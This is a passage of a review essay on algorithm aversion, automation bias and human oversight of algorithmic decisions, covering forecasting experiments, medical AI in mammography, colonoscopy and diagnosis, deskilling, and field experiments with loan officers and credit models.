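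In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people who guessed a weight from a photograph gave advice 45% weight if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30% if it was labelled as coming from other people. The figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for predictions of how much a stranger would like a possible romantic partner. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, many of them from a society for the study of judgement and decision-making, to guess the result of the romantic experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

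People may give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the advice came either from one randomly chosen earlier participant or from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. A person who wants to be accurate should usually move about halfway towards one stranger's guess. Logg and colleagues argue that the same person should move all the way to the average of 314 guesses, because one more guess would barely change it. Participants moved 24% of the way towards the stranger's guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they fell further short of the recommended weight with the algorithm.

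Logg and colleagues then used the airline task from the 2015 experiments, without the practice stage, and asked 403 people which forecast should determine their pay. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. In 2015, people who had no practice on this task split about evenly between the model and themselves, so the share varies between samples.

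| Experiments | What people decided | Errors seen beforehand | Alternative to the algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | Which forecaster to rely on for the paid round | Some groups saw them, others did not | Own forecasts, or another participant's | People who saw the model's errors chose it less often |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2016, first two experiments | Whether to use the model, with or without adjustments | None, but everyone knew the average error | Own forecasts | 32–47% chose a fixed model and 68–76% an adjustable one |
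| Logg and colleagues, photograph, songs and romance | How far to revise an estimate | None | The same advice with a human label | Weight of 37–45% for the algorithm and 21–30% for people |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Which forecaster to rely on for one paid forecast | None | Own forecast, or another participant's | 66% and 88% chose the algorithm |

These findings are compatible. Many people are willing to use an algorithm before they see it make mistakes, particularly if the alternative is a stranger's judgement. They become less willing once they have seen its errors or if using it means giving up their own judgement. It probably also matters whether they take the algorithm's advice or delegate the forecast to it, because only advice lets them keep part of their original estimate. However, the experiments differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing them does not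 show how much each one contributes.

### Pooled results

Researchers have since run many more experiments, but they do not all define algorithm aversion the same way. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023) notes that some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others include any general disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. The difference matters when someone averages the results, because a patient who prefers a doctor to a less accurate machine has made no mistake.

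MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, which statistically pools the results of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable and that the task does not call for personal treatment. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer may not, even when the AI is more accurate, because patients want someone to consider their own circumstances.

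The supplement to Qin and colleagues' *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025) reports the size of these preferences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive *d* means people preferred the AI. One version of the analysis splits the tasks at the median ratings for capability and need for personal treatment.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
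|---|---|---|
| AI rated more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI rated less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

The pattern held when outliers and lower-quality studies were excluded, but results within each group varied widely. Even in the one group where people preferred AI on average, 80% of new results should fall between −0.26 and +0.66.

The theory is about what people perceive, so it is a weakness that a group of coders, not the participants, judged how capable the AI seemed and how personal the task was (MIT Sloan, *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*). The bottom row of the table may reflect good sense, since people should avoid an AI that does the job worse. The top right figure is the closest to algorithm aversion, but it relies on the coders' impressions of capability rather than on measured accuracy. The newest articles on Qin and colleagues' list date from 2022, so the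 analysis provides little evidence about reactions to today's language models.

In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers, covering 76,142 people. The average effect was *d* = −0.21, a small preference against AI. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to a human would be more favourable than one responding to an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

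Zehnle and colleagues found that the aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years and was weaker in more realistic experiments. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small and decreasing aversion in 287 results from more than 119,000 people. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

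The decline could have several causes. AI has improved and people have got used to it, but researchers have also changed which systems and tasks they study. Zehnle and colleagues found the clearest change in consumers' opinions, such as how competent they judge an AI to be. These opinions are quite different from how an overseer acts after the AI has made a serious mistake.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found that people did not systematically favour human answers over algorithmic ones. Participants evaluated answers to factual and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. However, it is easier to be impartial when judging a finished answer than when handing over a decision.

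An average preference near zero can also hide strong preferences in both directions. In an experiment on investment funds run by people or by algorithms, *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (2021) found roughly equal numbers of participants who were averse to algorithms and participants who favoured them. Those who expected less of the algorithms gave more weight to the algorithms' disappointing results.

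Researchers have tried many remedies besides adjustment. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments and found that the remedies reduced aversion by a small amount, with an average effect size of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The most promising changes included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

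Neither of those remedies helps people tell a right answer from a wrong one, so an employer could use them just as well to promote a bad model. Showing people how a model works could in principle help them do this. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes greater transparency as a promising approach because people often reject algorithms they cannot understand. But Dietvorst and colleagues noted in 2015 that transparency could also put people off by making it obvious that the algorithm will make mistakes.

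### From participants to overseers

People in the 2015 and 2016 experiments forecast real outcomes and were paid for accuracy, which makes the results stronger than answers to a questionnaire. But they were mostly students and online workers, they could gain at most $10, and they did the task once, with no manager reviewing their choices. Many other experiments on the subject are more artificial. In one that Logg and colleagues describe, people imagined being patients and said whether they would follow a recommendation to have an operation.

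People's stated views of an algorithm can also differ from their behaviour. In their meta-analysis, Qin and colleagues found more favourable results in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. Li and colleagues combine the two in a single measure of acceptance, so their average is a poor guide to what an employee would do.

Many of the pooled studies also measure the reactions of the customers, patients or job applicants affected by a decision. Overseers may see the same system differently. In an example from MIT Sloan, a recruiter regards ranking CVs as an impersonal job that AI does well, while the applicants regard their applications as very personal. A study of the applicants would find aversion to a system that the recruiter was happy to use.

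Evidence on professionals is scarcer. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated a man's weight and made three forecasts about business and world events, with advice labelled as human or algorithmic. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic, while the professionals gave little weight to either kind. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled human. When it was labelled algorithmic, the professionals did worse because they discounted advice that helped the public.

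Three forecasts are weak evidence for a conclusion about expertise, and the advice was not always good. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions in response to a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and sanctions were imposed on 29 December. But the result resembles that of a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which Dietvorst and colleagues cite. In that experiment, people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and performed worse as a result. In both studies, the more expert participants may have overrated their own judgement without being averse to algorithms.

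Surveys show that many professionals do not use formulas. Dietvorst and colleagues cite one in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used them to make predictions. But a survey of use does not show why the others did not use them, and some may never have had a suitable formula.

In the practice stage of the 2015 experiments, participants also learned the right answer within seconds, which overseers seldom do. A loan officer may wait two years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and by then may not remember what the model recommended. A fund manager who watches a model lose money every day is in a position more like the participants', but has far more to lose than a $10 bonus.

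## Experiments on people who accept a machine's errors

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* kept trusting a navigation system after it had stopped working, which is the opposite of the mistake Dietvorst's forecasters made. Experimenters study this kind of over-reliance by giving people a machine that is usually right but is set up to be wrong in a few cases, and making sure they have the means to notice the errors.

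### A simulated flight with a fallible aid

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier divided these failures into two kinds. People make errors of *commission* when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it, and errors of *omission* when they miss a problem that the machine didn't signal.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and some gauges, and press the right button when the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of the students, a computer aid announced these events and named the button to press. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six, and on another six it gave an instruction that the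 map or gauges contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were.

On average, students handled the following numbers of events correctly.

| Type of event | Number of events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid announces nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
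| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students who had no aid and so had to keep watching. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. Even so, the aid was worth having because its help with the other 88 events outweighed both kinds of error.

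The students were much less useful as overseers. Acting alone, the aid would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, and with a student in charge the average was 88.7. The average student correctly handled 5.6 of the 12 events that the aid got wrong, but mishandled 5.0 of the 88 that it got right.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Even so, some said afterwards that it had let them off-load responsibility, and these students made more errors of both commission (a correlation of 0.66) and omission (0.44).

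In a second experiment, with 144 students, half of the crews had a co-pilot to share the monitoring. This made no measurable difference, and neither did telling students that they must check the aid's instructions or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, which modestly supports laws that ask organisations to make overseers aware of automation bias. But it did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because no instruction appeared on the screen in those cases to remind students to check.

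The co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems, so a second person with nothing else to do might have helped more. But Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which two-person crews of real pilots showed automation bias too.

### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives most attention to those that seem to need it. Reliable automation seems to need little, so the person checks it less often and misses failures that occur between checks. In the laboratory, people who only had to watch the automation noticed nearly all of its failures, but missed many when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Parasuraman and Manzey found this weakness in both experts and novices, and practice did not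 eliminate it.

Checking a machine's decisions less often can be sensible. Suppose a loan officer takes ten minutes to read a whole file, and doing so reveals half of the model's errors. If the model is wrong about 15% of applicants, the officer finds an average of one error per 133 minutes of reading. If it is wrong about 1%, finding one takes 2,000 minutes, or more than four working days. An officer with other work should probably read fewer files as the model improves. This becomes complacency only when the harm from the errors that get through outweighs the time saved.

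A better algorithm can lead to worse decisions if the people using it reduce their effort too much. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs with help from an algorithm whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time and effort, were more likely to accept its recommendations automatically, and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference.

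In the accuracy formula from the theory of overriding, *a* + *o*(2*p* − 1), the better algorithm raised *a*, but the recruiters' own contribution, *o*(2*p* − 1), fell by more. In other settings, the fall may not outweigh the rise in *a*. A fall in effort matters most when the overseer has something to add, and a person who is far less accurate than the algorithm may have little to add.

A recommendation can also influence how people read the evidence they do look at. An officer who sees "decline" before opening the file may look for reasons to decline, find one and stop. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, which means staying too close to the first answer one sees. In Logg and colleagues' experiments on algorithm appreciation, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any advice, which gave them their own anchor.

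Whether people answer before or after seeing a machine's answer affects how much they agree with it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

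Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

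The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81% and 25%, and for the most experienced, 82% and 46%. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced misgraded just over half of those mammograms.

These gaps probably exaggerate the harm. They compare readings after right and wrong suggestions, without an unaided reading as a baseline, so they include any help the right suggestions gave. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI-assisted diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists might check more carefully when a patient does, but they also have less reason to check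 a system that is almost always right.

An eye-tracking study from the University of Nottingham tested specialists both with and without AI, a comparison missing from Dratsch and colleagues' figures. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 specialists read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the specialists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, a large rise in errors of omission.

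The specialists did not make a matching error of commission. In the 14 cases where the tool had marked healthy tissue, the share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. They seem to have been much better at dismissing a mark they could inspect than at noticing that one was missing. They also moved their gaze to a new spot slightly less often on the cancers that the tool had missed (0.44 times a second, against 0.47), but such a small change can hardly explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some may have looked at the cancer and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless.

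It is unclear whether people accept these errors because they come from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent. A hospital that replaced the AI with a confident colleague who made the same mistakes might do no better. Researchers have also not found clear over-reliance in every profession, and the main exception is judges.

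### Advice from a language model

Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons, which might make their errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. The researchers offered half of the doctors the model's real recommendations, and offered the other half recommendations with serious errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

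Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors with the real recommendations averaged 84.9% and doctors with the faulty ones 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

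NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors used the model, although they didn't have to. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The model's errors still misled some of them, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether doctors would be better off without the model.

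Doctors can also fail to use a language model's good answers. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with the usual reference tools, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

Doctors in one trial accepted errors that the researchers had planted, and doctors in the other left most of a model's advantage unused. Both results would be expected if the doctors could not easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Sánchez suggests that this depends on how hard the answer is to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an image in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making it. Neither trial tested this idea. Goh and colleagues also suggested poor prompting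 and attachment to a first impression as possible explanations.

### Combining a person's judgement with a machine's

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists some cases with an AI's predictions and some without, and some with contextual information, meaning facts about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

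Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. To see why the second is a mistake, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, and the AI gives a warning that is also four times as common in ill patients. If the two signs were independent, the odds of pneumonia would be 16 to 1, a chance of 94%. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its warning adds no information, and the chance is only 80%.

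Because of this, a person can rely on a machine too little and too much at the same time. Radiologists tend to discount an AI that disagrees with them, and when it agrees, they may count the same shadow twice as evidence. Telling them to trust the AI more would help with the first mistake but not the second. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid both mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

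*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The results behind this average varied with who was better at the task. Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are better at a task may also be better at spotting wrong advice about it, whereas someone who is worse than the AI will often be wrong to override it. If this pattern holds, human involvement will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves.

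This standard is severe, though. A person working with a machine can do worse than the better of the two would alone and still do better than the person alone, as Skitka's students did with their aid. An organisation may also not know which of the two is better, or may be unable to let the AI decide by itself. For a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge, the useful comparison is between doctors with AI and doctors without it.

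The best evidence from real patients favours AI-supported mammogram reading over the standard reading by two radiologists. MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, which can be a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). Some radiologists in the trial may well have overlooked cancers that the AI did not mark, but any such losses were smaller than the gains. Nobody has yet shown that AI-supported reading affects deaths from breast cancer.

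### Alerts that people learn to dismiss

When a machine raises too many false alarms, people make the opposite error and dismiss correct warnings. In hospitals, for example, prescribing software may warn a doctor of an allergy, a clash with another drug or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor can override the warning. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

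These rates do not show that doctors were wrong. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, analysed about 157,000 alerts and had reviewers judge a sample of the overrides. Doctors overrode roughly half of the alerts, and the reviewers judged 53% of the sampled overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with weak kidneys almost equally often (77% and 78%), but the reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

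Like the two branches of the invented lender, these alerts had nearly the same override rate but very different override accuracy. A hospital that tried to lower the rate for both would make doctors follow many useless allergy warnings. It would do better to remove the weak allergy alerts and find out why doctors dismiss the kidney ones. The figures don't cover dangerous prescriptions for which the software gave no alert. They also don't show whether doctors considered each warning or clicked past it, since a doctor who overrides an alert without reading it may still be right to override it.

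Alerts can be worth answering even when most of them are false. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of the cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. There were about seven false alerts for every true one, so answering them all is still worthwhile if catching one case of sepsis matters more than avoiding about seven needless checks. Doctors see these alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard for any of them to work out how often the model is right.

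Repeated alerts may also lose their effect within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. About half used AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The measure was the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. With AI, the rate was 49.9% for a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% for later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% all day.

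Ordinary tiredness should have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, so the pattern fits alert fatigue. But the researchers inferred that fatigue from the order of the procedures, and doctors may have differed in which patients they saw later in the day. Even at its lowest, the AI-assisted rate was no worse than the unassisted rate, so the AI's benefit had disappeared but there was no sign of net harm.

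In a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system, half thought that the colonoscopy AI gave too many false alerts and a quarter worried about over-reliance, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

Every experiment so far concerns what people do while the machine is running. If they also get worse at the task itself, they will be less able to catch the machine's errors and to take over when it fails.

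A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues made this worry prominent. It examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland, during the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it. The adenoma detection rate in these procedures fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

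A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of anything else that changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been more hurried or more tired. Osmani also asks whether a doctor with decades of experience could lose skill in three months, or whether the doctors had just changed their habits. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted there, notes that the endoscopy department went through major changes in the middle of the study.

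A change of habit would still matter to a patient whose doctor has no AI that day, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. In a letter about the study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov cite evidence that doctors' eyes travel less over the screen when AI is running, and suggest that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign reading in another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to others, such as making sure that no stretch of the colon stays hidden from view. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not proof. They also suggest that the favourable trials may make AI look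 more useful than it is, because doctors in the comparison groups may have already grown used to AI and so do worse without it than they once did.

Two other studies found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). In procedures without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced kept improving, and the rest stayed at the same level. Three years is a better test of lasting skill than three months. But the study covered a single centre, and the research team included developers of the AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

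*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a trial that measured doctors' performance before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. Among seven inexperienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After its removal the share was 36.3%, not significantly different from the starting level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. The results show no loss of skill and no clear lasting improvement, but with only seven of these doctors, the trial could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

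The evidence for lasting skill loss is therefore weak, and almost all of it comes from one procedure. A hospital can still guard against such loss. In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. If that practice took place on patients, doctors would miss some growths that the AI would have helped them find. In one randomised trial of 685 people that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. Practice on simulators, which the letter also suggests, would avoid this harm.

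## Field experiments and loan records in lending

Most of the experiments so far used students, online workers or doctors reading test cases. Lenders record what each borrower repays, so researchers can study loan officers at their ordinary work and measure their decisions in money. Some studies compare officers with a machine that does the whole job. Others, which matter more for oversight, examine what officers add when they see the machine's answer and make the final decision.

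### Machines and people sharing one stream of applications

When someone buys a car on credit from a US dealer, the dealer usually sends the application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. At each lender, an underwriter decides whether to bid and at what interest rate. In 2013 a large lender that served buyers with poor credit launched software that could do the underwriter's whole job. The lender then randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter.

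Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analysed the results in *Rise of the Machines*. About 2 million applications went through this lottery and led to about 140,000 loans. Loans underwritten by the machine earned a profit of about 29.1% of the money invested, against 26.4% for loans underwritten by people, a relative improvement of 10.2%. About 21.9% of the machine's borrowers defaulted, against 23.5% of the others, although the machine charged 0.44 percentage points more interest on average. Part of the profit is an estimate because many of the loans were still running. Among the roughly 19,000 loans old enough to have reached full term, the profit gap was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for all loans.

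The machine and the underwriters brought in roughly equal numbers of loans, so higher prices don't seem to have reduced the number of loans won. If they had, a higher profit on each loan would be a poor measure of success.

The machine's advantage over human underwriters was largest with difficult borrowers, the group that advocates of human underwriting often say needs human judgement. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported an advantage of 4.1 percentage points of profit for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points for the quarter with the highest. People and the machine did about equally well on the simplest loans.

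Some of the gap probably came from how the lender paid its staff. According to *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the paper, underwriters earned a monthly commission and bid against three to ten other lenders for each loan. They could therefore gain from winning a loan at too low a price, which is an agency problem. The lender also restricted risky borrowers' access to loans above 125% of the car's value. Human-underwritten loans bunched just below this limit, where the underwriters took on riskier borrowers and undercut the machine's interest rates by more than usual. The machine's profit advantage on these loans grew to 7.5 points.

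Dealers sometimes gave underwriters soft information about a borrower that was not in the application. But a dealer wants to sell the car, and so had a reason to describe the borrower favourably.

The experiment shows that the machine did better than underwriters working under this lender's commission scheme. A different scheme might have closed part of the gap without any software. Because the machine and the underwriters made their decisions separately, the experiment cannot show what an underwriter would have added after seeing the machine's decision.

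### A slider for adjusting the score

Suppliers often deliver goods to other businesses and let them pay later. The Credit2B platform helps suppliers decide how much credit to give each customer. Its neural network predicts whether the customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with the platform to add a slider that let suppliers raise or lower the recommended limit. They gave it to a random half of 428 suppliers and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other half had no slider but could still depart from the recommendation when they extended credit. The experiment therefore compares suppliers who had more discretion with suppliers who had less, not people with a machine acting alone.

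Departures from the recommended limits grew by 18% more among suppliers with the slider. These suppliers moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved relative to the control group's.

The reduction in credit risk came entirely from very opaque customers, which were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For private firms that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. The model apparently had enough data on these firms, including information that a supplier might once have needed personal contact to get. If so, the value of an overseer's soft information depends on what data the model has, and may shrink as the model gains new sources.

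Suppliers also made large adjustments for customers that competitors were trying to win. For these customers, the slider led to worse credit risk but a larger increase in later sales orders. This is another case of the omitted-payoff problem, because the model predicted late payment, while a supplier may accept some late payment in return for more business. Whether these overrides were profitable depends on the margin on the extra sales.

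Costello and colleagues caution that the experiment was short and that trade credit may differ from other lending. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

### Disagreeing at the right time

A slider lets people disagree with a model but does not help them decide when to do so. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's help. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had about applicants and whether they could see the reasons for the algorithm's recommendations. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, which was uncommon in the research that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

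In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says the groups in the experiment differed in whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The article's introduction, however, describes loan officers who were "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI, which sounds like an instruction to be sceptical. People who saw the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were more likely to be right when they did. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. These were mainly approvals of good applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, and the number of approved borrowers who defaulted did not rise significantly.

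The most useful cue was a recommendation that seemed to contradict itself, such as a rejection when most of the factors the algorithm highlighted were favourable. Such a contradiction is evidence about that particular recommendation, and evaluators who responded to it tended to override the algorithm when it was wrong. Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm because they weighed the facts differently, but Wang and colleagues found that these differences did not improve decisions. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. A bank that simply told its officers to question the AI would probably get more overrides, but not necessarily better ones.

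### A banker's final say, and how customers respond to it

In lending, the overseer's decision is usually final, but in financial advice a customer still has to decide whether to follow it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied both decisions at two branches of a large German savings bank, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten past loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew, which avoided the selective-label problem. The bankers recommended whether to invest, saw an AI's rating of the risk, and then gave a final recommendation. Their final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70% of the time and were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.23).

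Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not lower the quality of the advice. But the study included so few bankers that the result could reflect anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. If the result is taken at face value, the accuracy formula implies that the bankers were right in about 45% of the cases where they and the AI differed.

Next, 130 customers received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, both before and after getting advice. The researchers told them, at random, that the advice came from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker alone. After adjustment for differences in the advice, customers followed the banker with an AI 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI alone. On the four loans where both gave identical advice, customers followed the banker with an AI 79% of the time and the AI alone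 68% of the time.

Customers followed the advice about equally often whether or not they knew the banker had used an AI. This suggests that they did not expect two advisers to be more accurate than one. Another experiment, conducted online with 100 people, pointed to emotional trust in the human adviser as an explanation, especially when the decision felt uncertain.

This extra trust helped customers because the advice was correct for seven of the ten loans. The AI's own advice was equally accurate, so the banker's involvement benefited customers without making the advice more accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that if the AI were unreliable, customers could be worse off because a banker's name would lead them to trust bad advice.

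### A lender that brought its loan officers back

The fullest record of loan officers working with a model comes from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's loan files and describes three phases. From 2016 to 2020, loan officers assessed each borrower using financial data and soft information, such as the borrower's business reputation. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system alone decided every application. Since then, officers have again made the final decision, but they now see the AI's recommendation first.

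The company ended full automation for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer charge enough interest to offset a high risk of default. Competition had also pushed the company to seek new kinds of small-business clients, for whom it thought soft information would matter more. Neither reason implies that the AI had performed badly by its own past standard, or that managers disliked it. The AI continued to assess every application, so the company had not abandoned it.

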